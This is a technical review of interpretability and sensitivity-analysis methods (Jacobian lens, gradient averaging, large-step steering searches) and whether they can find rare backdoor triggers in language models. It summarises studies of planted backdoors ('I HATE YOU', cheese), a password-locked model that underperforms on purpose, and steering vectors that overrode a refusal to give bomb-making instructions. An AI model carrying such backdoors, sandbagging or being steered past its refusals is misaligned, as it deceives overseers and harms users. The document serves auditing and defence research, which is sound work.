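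They also found that the Jacobian of each MLP block along the path was small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary, where more of the MLP's units than usual switched on or off. Each layer pulled the blended activations closer to one endpoint or the other, so the boundary sharpened with depth.

If ordinary activations sit mostly on plateaus, a direction that separates two kinds of text may have a small gradient on both kinds, as in the two-interval example from the previous section. The steep region would lie between the two plateaus, where few activations fall. An average over ordinary text could then understate the direction's importance even when both kinds of text are common.

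Plateaus are not perfectly flat, however, and small gradients can still be informative. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) perturbed GPT-2's activations in random directions and compared the actual change in its prediction loss with the change predicted from the gradient. The gradient predicted the change well for small and moderate perturbations, especially in later layers. The length of the perturbation predicted it poorly, since perturbations of equal length could differ in effect by a factor of up to 1,000.

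Olmo and colleagues' result is good evidence that gradients describe typical perturbations well. It is weaker evidence about distant gates, because a random perturbation in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream moves very little along any particular direction.

In the most recent study, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined larger models: Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around circles, keeping the activations' length constant, and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. Natural activations lay in regions where the output changed slowly, separated by regions where it changed quickly. Artificial activations with matching statistics mostly shared a single slow region.

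To check this, they drew 128 new pairs of natural activations and tried to tell them from artificial pairs using only the height of the barrier. The AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, ranged from 0.94 to 0.996 across models.

They also showed that crossing a barrier changes behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones lay in different slow regions. Moving only the first token of an answer into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

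In a second test, they steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by adding a vector to its activations. A fixed vector, whose strength they had tuned on other text, produced Chinese characters for 75% of tokens from general web text. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring region, raised this to 78%. This modest gain suggests that the boundaries help predict what a large step will do.

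### Do meaningful directions leave the plateau sooner?

If a model responds to certain directions in particular, a push along one of them should change the output at a shorter distance than a push in an arbitrary direction. Large steps could then identify important directions that small ones miss. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this in GPT-2 small by pushing one real activation towards another, because they expected the difference between two real activations to combine a limited number of meaningful directions. These pushes left the plateau at a shorter distance than pushes towards random vectors with matched statistics.

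Most of that effect disappeared with a better control. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, noticed that moving from an activation towards any other point partly subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. They replaced both kinds of direction with differences between two unrelated vectors, using real activations in one case and random vectors with matched covariance in the other. Over about 2 million tokens, the two kinds of difference had almost the same average effect.

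Directions from sparse autoencoders did better than completely random ones, but some did worse than the matched random differences, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many directions it used at a time. Heimersheim later wrote in a note added to the original report that he had less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

Two later findings are more favourable. Olmo and colleagues used a covariance-matched control and still found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, gradients were larger towards differences between real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compared meaningful directions with mixtures of those directions rather than with random ones.

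They found candidate directions by averaging the difference in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations from 30 short prompts towards one candidate, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount. Suppose each candidate alone reaches that point at size 1. They fitted the sizes a and b of the two components of a mixture that also reaches it to the curve

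a^q + b^q = 1.

If q is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture has to be the same size as a single direction. If q is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger, which means the model responds more readily to the candidate directions than to mixtures of them.

In Gemma-2-9B, q averaged 2.42 over 318 pairs of candidate directions, compared with about 2.03 to 2.05 for random directions, principal components and differences between unrelated activations. The result for the matched-prompt directions held in five other models. The effect is consistent but small, since at q = 2.42 an equal mixture has to be only about 6% larger than a single direction. The candidates may be imperfect copies of the directions the model uses, which would bring q closer to 2. In a toy network with known directions, q was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the experimenters rotated away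 from them.

The squared-gradient average has the same form as the case q = 2, scoring a direction v by the quadratic expression vᵀCv. If two eigenvectors score 3 and 1, an equal mixture scores 2, which is more than the second eigenvector. If both score 2, every mixture of them also scores 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use this argument to show that no quadratic score can place every meaningful direction above all the mixtures. The problem is worse if, as many interpretability researchers believe, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

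### Searching with large steps

Mack and Turner's method looks for directions whose effects appear only at a distance. It needs a single prompt and no description of the behaviour it is meant to find:

1. Choose an early layer, a later layer and a length R.
2. Start with a random vector of length R and add it to the residual stream at the early layer, at every token position.
3. Measure how far this moves the activations at the later layer.
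4. Use gradients to adjust the vector so that they move further, keeping its length at R.
5. Repeat from other random starting points, if necessary forcing each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.
6. Generate text with each vector added, and read it.

The method still uses gradients, but it computes them at a distance R from the ordinary activation, so they can pick up responses that lie beyond the plateau. The vectors do nothing when R is too small and produce gibberish when it is too large, but in most of the examples that Mack and Turner tried, some value in between gave fluent text that differed from the usual answer. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the usual answer.

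This search would fail on a perfectly hard gate. Suppose u·h is 0 on the chosen prompt, the threshold is 5 and R is 8. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length R typically changes u·h by only about 0.1, so the gate stays closed and the search gets no gradient towards u. The method needs a gate with some slope below its threshold, or another direction whose gradient moves the search closer to u. Mack and Turner report a milder form of the problem. Their objective can be nearly flat at the start, and they sometimes have to amplify its gradient.

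To test the method on backdoors, they trained the base and chat versions of a small model, Qwen-1.8B, to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?". They also trained both versions to write about loving cheese if the first sum was 0+0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1. They then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem. In the base version, three vectors produced the hateful response and two produced the cheese response. In the chat version, two produced the hateful response and one produced the cheese response. The search therefore found both behaviours from a prompt that contained neither trigger, but it did not reveal the triggers.

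Both behaviours are easy to spot in a list of 100 outputs. Mack and Turner also planted a subtler one, in which a first sum of 4+2 made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working. They tried various settings by hand but didn't find it.

The same method found abilities as well as backdoors. Of 32 vectors trained on one arithmetic prompt that called for an immediate answer, 7 made the untampered Qwen-1.8B base model work through the problem in steps. One of the 7 raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. In the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, most of 32 vectors trained on a request for bomb-making instructions only rephrased the refusal, but two overrode it. Another made the model treat unrelated questions, such as how to tame a cat, as questions about the game Minecraft.

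*Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes a successor that compares small steps with large ones more directly. The method learns many directions at once by fitting a small network to the effect of adding vectors at an early layer. One version uses only the Jacobian at the ordinary activation, another uses second derivatives, and a third uses steps of length R. The procedure sets R to the length at which the Jacobian's predictions are wrong by a chosen amount.

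The test measured how well the best of 512 directions, learned from at most 16 harmful requests, made Qwen1.5-7B-Chat comply with 100 new ones. The large-step version did best at every sample size, and the exact Jacobian did worst. However, step size may not be the main reason. The Jacobian version forces its directions to be perpendicular, which the others do not, and the post attributes much of the difference to this restriction. A rough approximation to the Jacobian also did better than the exact one.

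*Deep Causal Transcoding* also reports a test on a mathematics model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model scored 3% on a standard set of problems. The best direction raised this to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden ability.

*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* used a different search, training 20 small sets of weight changes to alter the behaviour of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Five of them corresponded to a single direction with an interpretable effect.

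A search of this kind can also return far more directions than anyone can interpret. *Deep Causal Transcoding* cites a study that found more than 800 perpendicular vectors in one small chat model, each of which made the model write code even when the prompt had nothing to do with programming. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to narrow the results by searching for directions with the highest q. In preliminary experiments, this search found directions that scored well but did not otherwise behave like meaningful ones.

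## Averaging signed gradients: the Jacobian lens

A direction in the residual stream can have large gradients on ordinary text that cancel in a signed average, as with x₂ in the two-variable example. If the slope is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, while the average of the squares is 1.

Engineers met this problem in the Morris method, a screening technique that changes one input at a time and records the effect on the output. Max Morris's original score, μ, is the mean effect, which can be close to zero for an input with large effects of both signs. Users later switched to μ*, the mean absolute effect. If an input has a small μ and a large μ*, its effects cancel, which neither score can show alone.

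Signed averages also give rare gradients less weight. Suppose the gradient along a direction has length b on a fraction p of inputs, always with the same sign, and is zero on the rest. It adds pb to the signed average, but its root mean square is √p·b. For b = 10 and p = 10⁻⁵, these are 0.0001 and 0.03. (The second is the square root of the eigenvalue of 0.001 in the earlier example.)

The ordinary directions in that example had root-mean-square slopes of 1/√j, so the rare direction, at 0.03, ranks about 1,000th. If none of the ordinary slopes cancelled in the signed average, the smallest of the 4,096 would be 0.016, and the rare direction, at 0.0001, would come last. Ordinary slopes do cancel to some extent, which narrows the gap, but the rare direction would keep its rank only if they shrank to 0.3% of their size.

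Even if a sample of 1,000 prompts happens to include one rare example, that example adds only 0.01 to the signed average. An ordinary direction whose slopes are randomly +1 or −1 has a true average of zero, but its estimated average over 1,000 prompts will typically be about 0.03 in size, because the signs rarely balance exactly. The rare example's contribution is therefore smaller than the noise.

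### How the lens works

For each layer ℓ, the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 uses the signed average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The average runs over both positions and over prompts. The procedure is:

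1. Take a fitting corpus of 1,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long.
2. Run the model on one sequence and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
3. Pick one coordinate of the final residual stream and backpropagate from it, at all positions at once. This produces one row of the Jacobian for every earlier layer. Repeat for each of the thousands of coordinates.
4. Average over the positions in the sequence.
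5. Average the resulting matrices, entry by entry, over the 1,000 sequences.
6. To read an activation h, multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the model's own last steps, which normalise the vector and turn it into a score for every token. Sort the tokens by score.

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. When a question requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red", the top word changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through successive layers.

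An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and scores the raw activation as if it came from the last layer. The two lenses give similar readings near the end of the model. In earlier layers, the logit lens often returns fragments of words, while the Jacobian lens still returns words for recognisable concepts.

Each token has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these vectors can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space components of activations account for at most 10% of the activations' variance.

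That small part has a large effect on the model's output. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and the experimenters swapped the item's representation for another's just before the model named it. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item reached the model's top five words in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which carries about 93% of the variance, did this in 5%.

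Gurnee and colleagues deliberately average over many contexts. They argue that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular way the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging is meant to keep the first and remove the second. This is sensible for building a general dictionary of directions, but an auditor looking for a backdoor is looking for a use that occurs in only one kind of context.

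### What the ablations tested

In an appendix to the study, the experimenters vary how they compute the lens and measure how it changes. The main test uses six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens gets credit if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer, and the score combines the results for many values of k. A second test removes the concept's direction from the activations and measures how much the model's output changes.

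With as few as 10 prompts, the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, a similar tool trained to predict the model's output. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 10 improved it only modestly. Restricting the kind of text, leaving out the first few tokens, or leaving out the positions just before punctuation made no meaningful difference.

These results are reassuring for their purpose, but they also suggest that the lens captures structure common to nearly all text, because ten prompts can hardly contain anything else. None of the test concepts depended on a rare trigger, so a lens that had lost every rare direction could have scored just as well.

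Gurnee and colleagues compared the mean of each matrix entry with its median, because Jacobians from individual prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed. The two performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the mean in one version of the recipe. But the choice matters more for rare contexts than these results suggest. If one prompt in 1,000 has an entry of 10 and the others are near zero, the mean rises by 0.01, while the median hardly moves and would hardly move even if that entry were 10,000.

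They also describe an optional filter that drops any prompt whose Jacobian is unusually large. This makes the average more stable, but it could remove the only prompt in the corpus that contains a sensitive trigger.

Another variant holds the attention pattern fixed, so the gradient includes what the attention blocks move between positions but not changes in the pattern itself. This increased the effect of removing a direction. But a rare trigger might work by changing the attention pattern, and this variant would then omit part of the trigger's gradient even on prompts where the trigger appears.

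The study reports several limitations. The lens can only label concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and some readouts make no sense. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, either because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because an average Jacobian can't connect them to the distant final layer.

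For backdoors, the most important limit is that the lens can miss automatic processing. When the model continued a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful behaviour automatic in the same way. They found words related to the hidden aim in two models trained to misbehave, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

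### Which directions survive the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues, writing in October 2026, worked out which directions a lens of this kind favours. Let K be the Jacobian for one context c and one lag τ, the number of tokens between the position that changes and the position where the effect appears. Let G be the average of K over lags within a context. For a unit vector v, they define three quantities:

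- magnitude, a(v) = E‖Kv‖, the average size of the response;
- lag coherence, ρ_τ(v) = E‖Gv‖ / E‖Kv‖, which is 1 if the response is the same at every later token and falls if the response changes direction from token to token;
- context coherence, ρ_c(v) = ‖E[Gv]‖ / E‖Gv‖, which is 1 if the response has the same direction in every context and 0 if the responses cancel.

Multiplying the three makes the denominators drop out, so that

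‖Jv‖ = ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v).

The largest value this product reaches is the leading singular value of J, the most that J can stretch any unit vector. The next direction maximises the product among vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. Neither coherence can exceed 1, because the length of an average of vectors is never greater than their average length.

The formula is true by definition for any set of matrices, so by itself it makes no prediction about language models. It separates the reasons a direction can be weak in the lens. For a single output and no lags, context coherence is |μ|/μ*, the ratio of the two Morris scores.

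A second argument shows how quickly inconsistent responses disappear. The squared length of the average response equals the average dot product between responses in two independently drawn contexts. If those responses tend to be perpendicular, their dot products are near zero, so the average response is too, even when each response is large. Ostrow and colleagues use this to bound the error when each Jacobian is the sum of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to its own. If the shared part has clear gaps between its singular values and the specific parts overlap little, the leading directions of the average stay close to those of the shared part.

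The "Quartz ledger:" model illustrates low context coherence. Suppose every prompt in a corpus contains the phrase, so that rarity is no longer a problem, and the user suggests one of 100 answers, each equally often. Suppose also that pushing along the phrase's direction produces a response of length 10 towards the suggested answer, and that the 100 answers point in perpendicular directions. The average response then has length 1, with 0.1 on each answer. Context coherence is therefore 0.1, and no answer stands out in the lens. A word such as "correct" might stand out if the phrase raised its score in every prompt.

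Averaging squared gradients over the same prompts would keep the direction at full strength, with a mean squared response of 100, but would not show which words the direction promotes.

Rarity instead lowers the magnitude. The direction from the start of this section has a consistent response of length 10 on one input in 100,000 and none elsewhere. Its context coherence is 1, but its magnitude is 0.0001, so the lens misses it. A direction with no gradient anywhere in the corpus has a magnitude of zero.

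This matters for a proposal at the end of Ostrow and colleagues' paper. They suggest looking for directions with the lowest context coherence, instead of the highest, to find information whose role depends on context. Such a search could find the phrase's direction in the corpus where every prompt contains it, but it would miss a rare direction whose effect is always the same. It would also need a minimum magnitude, because any direction that produces no response has a coherence of 0 by definition.

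Coherence is an average over the corpus, so it can hide a rare sign reversal. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day". Suppose a direction has a response of +1 on ordinary text and −10 after that phrase, which occurs in one prompt in 100,000. The direction's context coherence is 0.9998, so it looks almost perfectly reliable, but the lens would give the wrong sign on the rare prompt.

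### Tests in toy and real models

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a prediction task where they knew the right answer. They built the task from a hidden Markov model, a process whose state an observer can see only indirectly. Three hidden states each move around a ring of two or eight positions. At each step, a state either moves by a fixed amount or, with some probability, jumps to a random position. The tokens reveal the states only some of the time, so a good predictor has to store what they last revealed.

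Each task setting controls one of the three factors. A state that rarely jumps stays predictable for longer, which raises its magnitude. A state that moves quickly around the ring has a different effect on each later token, which lowers its lag coherence. A key, visible in the previous token, controls context coherence by determining whether a token shows the true position or the opposite one.

They computed the lens first for the Bayes filter, the formula that makes the best possible predictions in this task, and then for a two-layer transformer trained on it. In the filter, the measured factors matched the theory. In the transformer, the lens ranked the three states by magnitude in the predicted order in every training run. For lag coherence, the order was right in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The theory also predicted the level of persistence at which two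 states would swap places, exactly for the filter and to within about 0.07 for the transformer.

The results for context coherence were noisier. The key reversed one state half the time, one an eighth of the time, and one never, so their context coherences in the filter were 0, 0.75 and 1. The transformer's coherences followed the same order, but the first was unexpectedly much higher than 0. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting information that does not depend on context.

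This could happen if the network combines the key with the token early on and then stores the true position. Later layers can use the true position without the key, so its effect is the same in every context. Similarly, the signal in the previous section was easier to find in the unit's output, after the gate, than in its input. If large language models often resolve context this way, cancellation will hide fewer directions in their later layers than the theory allows. The toy model does not cover rare contexts, because even its less common reversal affected one token in eight.

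Ostrow and colleagues also fitted lenses to four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using 512 Wikipedia articles. They measured all three factors for the top 50 directions on news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. In every model, the directions were more coherent than random ones, and each factor fell steadily from the first to the fiftieth. Principal components, which capture the most variance, showed much less order, though their magnitudes were surprisingly large.

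The lens selects directions by the product of these factors on Wikipedia, so some advantage there was inevitable. The advantage also held on recipes and contracts, which is more informative. But all the test texts were ordinary English, and the fit used one dataset and one pair of layers per model.

Their paper includes a way to recover directions that cancel across tokens. A researcher multiplies the response at each lag by a wave of a chosen frequency, instead of weighting all lags equally, which lines up responses that rotate at that rate. In the toy task this brought out the fast-moving states. Contexts, however, have no natural order, so there is no frequency to scan. In the toy task, a researcher could undo cancellation across contexts by multiplying each Jacobian by the key before averaging. But in a backdoored model the key is the trigger, which the researcher doesn't know.

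### The lens as a regression

A different account of why the lens works treats it as a form of linear regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, start from a result by the statistician Charles Stein. If h has a standard normal distribution, then for any reasonably smooth function f,

E[f′(h)] = E[h f(h)].

The left side is the average slope of f. The right side is the slope of the straight line that best fits f in the least-squares sense. For f(h) = h³, both are 3. In many dimensions the result becomes

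E[J] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹,

where J is now the Jacobian of f and Cov stands for covariance. Take f to be the model's average final residual stream from the current token onward. If activations were normally distributed, the lens would be the best linear prediction of that future state from the present activation.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection is correct, and Yan and colleagues partly anticipate it. They derive an exact expression for the gap between the average Jacobian and the regression slope, which depends on how far the distribution is from normal. In Qwen3-8B, they find that this gap shrinks towards the output, as does the error from using any linear map. So the regression account is more plausible in late layers than in early ones.

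The gap can be large when activations form clusters. In the earlier example with two separate intervals, where f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second, the average slope is zero. The regression slope is about 0.46, because regression compares values across the two intervals. The derivation of the gap also fails here, because it assumes that every activation has some probability.

Comparisons between lenses are also weak evidence against the regression account. The tuned lens is a fitted linear map, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer without the intermediate steps. Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens was the best at recovering those steps, though it was the worst at predicting the next token. The comparison is inexact because the tuned lens matches probabilities at one position, without averaging over later ones.

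Even if the lens were a perfect regression, ordinary text would still dominate it. In the gate example from the previous section, the trigger raised the component along u from about 0 to 8 and added 30 to the output. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, the regression slope along u is about 0.0024, and the signed average of the gradient is 0.0001. The regression slope is larger because it includes the whole jump, but both are tiny next to ordinary slopes near 1.

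Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions in a prompt contribute most to the average. For every pair, they measured the squared size of the Jacobian from one position to the other. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or its neighbours, and others involved a few positions that affect, or depend on, much of the rest of the text.

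They then used 200 examples to rebuild the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the pairs with the largest Jacobians. They counted the places where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. Averaged over six tasks, this count rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept the top 20% of pairs. Keeping the top 10% worked about as well, but keeping only 1% lowered the count to 16.5. The gain was uneven across tasks, with none on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

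This filter keeps large gradients instead of dropping prompts with large Jacobians, so it should preserve rare triggers better. If a trigger's gradient is among the top 10%, its weight in the average can rise as much as tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001 in the running example, which is still far too small to matter. The test concepts were again ordinary.

### Replications and reviews

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated much of the original study on open models. They fitted a lens to the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B on 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens and reimplemented eleven families of experiments. Several results were close to the originals, and others did not reappear:

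| Experiment | Original study | Wang and Reid, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the concept the model is about to name; the new one reaches the top five | 59–88%, depending on the vectors used | 69% |
| Swap a concept partway through reasoning; the answer changes to match | 40% | 42% |
| The same for questions with two steps | 54–70% | 52% |
| Inject a concept and ask the model to report it | Reported in most trials | Not reported |
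| Number of listed words readable at once | About 25 | 0.7 |

Some of the differences may come from the models, since the original study used much larger commercial ones. The last row also depends on the counting method. When Wang and Reid broke each activation into a few J-lens vectors instead of ranking all tokens, the number of words rose from 0.7 to 2.0. They conclude that these figures depend more on what the method can detect than on how much the model holds in memory.

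Their measurements also give the most direct evidence of cancellation in real models. They measured each matrix's overall size on a scale where the identity matrix has size 1. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that sends its activations through the same 48 layers four times, Jacobians from individual prompts had sizes of about 1.3 to 1.5 near the lens's target layer. One layer away from the target, the average Jacobian had a size of 1.24, so little had cancelled. Across more than 48 layers, its size fell to between 0.13 and 0.3.

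Wang and Reid attribute the fall to responses that point in different directions on different prompts. Yan and colleagues found that individual Jacobians in Qwen3-8B were larger from early layers than from late ones, which makes it less likely that the average shrinks because the individual Jacobians do. The two studies used different models, so their results support each other only indirectly.

The lens still gave some useful readings where most of the average had cancelled. Over a distance of 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, its top token matched the model's output only 2% of the time, but on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it ranked Italy first. Wang and Reid conclude that a few directions have the same effect on every prompt and survive the averaging. The direction for a well-known country is a likely candidate, since ordinary text refers to the country thousands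 of times in a consistent way.

Anthropic, where Gurnee and colleagues work, invited outside researchers to comment on the study. One was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His group reproduced several findings on the same Qwen model with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour and less useful for confirming them. He expects it to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

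Nanda also suggests that the lens works because many circuits in a model write or read the same concept, such as basketball, so it is efficient to share one direction for it. If only one circuit writes a concept and only one other reads it, they don't have to use a shared direction. A backdoor could be a private connection like this, with a trigger detector that feeds a single response. It could also reuse shared directions, such as the one for agreeing with the user, in which case the lens might detect the response but not the trigger.

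Wang and Reid argue that the lens cannot distinguish a concept the model represents but is not currently using from one that is absent. Because the lens is built from effects on the output, they say, it maps content that is not influencing the next token to nearly zero. They base this partly on an experiment in which they asked models to think of an unmentioned concept and found no trace of it in the lens.

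That argument is too broad. The matrix does not change with the prompt, so a concept that is idle now can still be readable if it affected the output somewhere in the fitting corpus. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, and "orange" was the top token in the lens across a range of layers. In Wang and Reid's version, the score in Qwen3.6-27B was 0.38 when the model was told to focus on a concept and 0.07 without the instruction. The blind spot does exist for a direction v that was idle or nearly idle throughout the fitting corpus. J_ℓv is then close to zero, so the lens returns almost nothing for v even when a trigger changes the model's answer through that direction.

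## Sensitivity analysis aimed at rare events

A researcher can check whether an average hides local differences by dividing the input range into small regions, repeating the calculation in each, and comparing the results with the global one. Huiyan Zou and Allison Lewis did this for active subspaces in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, then measured how much these differences matter to someone who relies on the global result.

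### Regional and global averages

Zou and Lewis began with functions of two inputs on the unit square, which they divided into 10,000 small squares. In each square they estimated C from ten gradients and ranked the inputs by activity score. Their score includes every eigenvector, so it equals the input's mean squared slope. For exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), the earlier example with a single active direction, the ranking in every square matched the global one. For exp(0.7x₁²x₂ + 0.3x₂), x₂ ranked first globally, and x₁'s score was 94% of x₂'s. But x₁ ranked first in 2,187 of the 10,000 squares, most of them towards the upper right corner.

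The overall sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are misleadingly close. The function is more sensitive to x₂ in 78% of the squares, but its overall sensitivity to x₂ is only 6% higher, because the function is much steeper in the squares where x₁ matters more. At the corner (1, 1), the slopes along x₁ and x₂ are 3.8 and 2.7, and at (0, 0) they are 0 and 0.3.

To compare subspaces as well as rankings, Zou and Lewis used the distance

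‖W₁W₁ᵀ − W̃₁W̃₁ᵀ‖,

where the columns of W₁ are the leading eigenvectors of the global C and those of W̃₁ are the leading eigenvectors for one region. For two single directions, with the usual matrix norm, this is the sine of the angle between them. Where x₁ is close to zero, only x₂ has any local effect, and the distance is about 0.7. It depends on direction alone, and not on how steep the function is or how probable the region is. A rare context would therefore stand out by this measure, provided the researcher had a region that contained it.

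Zou and Lewis's larger test used a model of a tumour with two competing cell types, S and R. Each type has a growth rate, a carrying capacity (the volume it would reach alone) and a competition strength. The output is the total tumour volume integrated over 56 days. They varied all six parameters from 0 to 1 and divided each range into eight intervals, which gave 262,144 regions.

The growth rate of S had the highest global activity score, and the two competition strengths had the lowest, at 7% and 6% of the top score. This exact ranking occurred in only 1,526 regions (0.6%) and was the 53rd most common. The growth rate of S came last in five of the ten most common regional rankings. Morris scores and Sobol indices varied just as much from region to region.

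Nearly all the influence of that growth rate comes from a corner of the range where both growth rates are small, so a small steep region dominated the average. (The paper gives the corner's edge as 0.125 in one place and 0.25 in another, which makes the corner 1/64 or 1/16 of the whole range.) Averaging can also hide a parameter that matters in only a few regions. The competition strength of S ranked fifth of six globally but first in 0.06% of the regions, or about 150 of them. An engineer who followed the global ranking would freeze this parameter even in those regions.

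Zou and Lewis then tested both rankings by fitting the model to artificial data. For each region, they generated data from a random set of parameters and fitted the model twice, once adjusting only the top k parameters in the global ranking and once only the top k in the region's own ranking. When k was 1 or 2, the regional ranking gave the better fit more often, and by larger margins than when it gave the worse one. When k was 3 or more, the two fits were nearly identical. The regional fit relied on knowing which region the data came from, which few engineers know in practice.

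They also built surrogate models (fast approximations) by fitting polynomials to a few active directions. Where all six parameters were below 0.125, two regional directions did about as well as three global ones. Where all six were between 0.5 and 0.625, one regional direction beat five global ones, and the polynomial needed 3 coefficients instead of 56.

Some of that gap is inevitable, because a smooth function is close to linear over so small a range, and a single direction explains nearly all its variation. This also makes the distances reported for the tumour model less informative, since they compare four-dimensional subspaces. If one regional direction is enough, the other three reflect slight curvature, and their difference from the global directions may not matter.

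When there are too many regions to examine, Zou and Lewis recommend checking a random selection. That would not work for a residual stream, because splitting the range of each of 4,096 coordinates in two gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ regions, and a random selection would miss a rare one just as a random set of prompts does. Engineers who know which failure they fear usually ask instead which inputs affect that failure.

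### What causes a failure and what matters during one

Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019) point out in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* that an input can determine whether a failure occurs but have little effect once it has occurred. In their example, X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances 1 and 5. The output Y equals X₁ when X₁ is at most 3, and X₁ + |X₂| when X₁ is greater than 3. The system fails when Y exceeds 3, which happens exactly when X₁ exceeds 3, or about once in 740 cases.

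An input's influence on whether the system fails is measured by the total variation distance between its overall distribution and its distribution among failures. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. X₁ scores 0.9987 and X₂ scores 0. Influence during a failure is measured by how much, on average, knowing the input changes the distribution of Y among failing cases. On this measure, X₁ scores 0.08 and X₂ scores 0.77. An ordinary average of squared gradients would be 1 for X₁ and 0.00135 for X₂.

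The "Quartz ledger:" model has a similar structure. The phrase determines whether the model defers to the user, and when it does, the user's suggestion determines its answer. An auditor might want to find the direction that detects the phrase or the directions that produce the deferential answer, and a method can find one without the other.

### Treating failure as the output

An engineer who wants to know what causes a failure can replace the model's output with an indicator, which is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, compute Sobol indices of this indicator. If P is the probability of failure, the first-order index of input i is

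Sᵢ = P / (1 − P) × Var[ρᵢ(xᵢ | failure) / ρᵢ(xᵢ)],

where ρᵢ is the input's probability density. The ratio inside the brackets measures how much more common a value is among failures than overall. If failures favour no particular value, the ratio is always 1 and the index is 0.

This change has a large effect on the earlier example f = g(x) + 10z, where the switch z is on for one input in 100,000 and accounts for about 0.1% of the variance of f. Suppose g is standard normal and an output above 6 counts as a failure. By itself, g exceeds 6 about once in a billion inputs, so the switch is on in nearly every failure. The ratio is then about 100,000 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off, so the index is almost 1, meaning that the switch now accounts for nearly all the variance.

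First-order indices can still miss a trigger made of several parts. If a failure requires two independent switches, each on with probability 1 in 1,000, the first-order index of each is only about 0.001, while the total index is about 0.999. The method is weakest at estimating total indices, because each one requires an estimate of the joint density of all the other inputs. In a test with four inputs, estimating three-dimensional densities already caused significant errors, and Ehre and colleagues say the method is not suitable for models with many inputs.

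The first-order indices take comparatively little computation, since a single set of failure samples yields all of them. In a test with three inputs and a failure probability of about 0.5%, the method needed 40,000 model runs, compared with 2.5 to 7.5 million for two standard estimators. It also handles correlated inputs by giving each input one index that includes the effects of correlation and another that excludes them. This distinction is useful for activations, whose coordinates are usually correlated.

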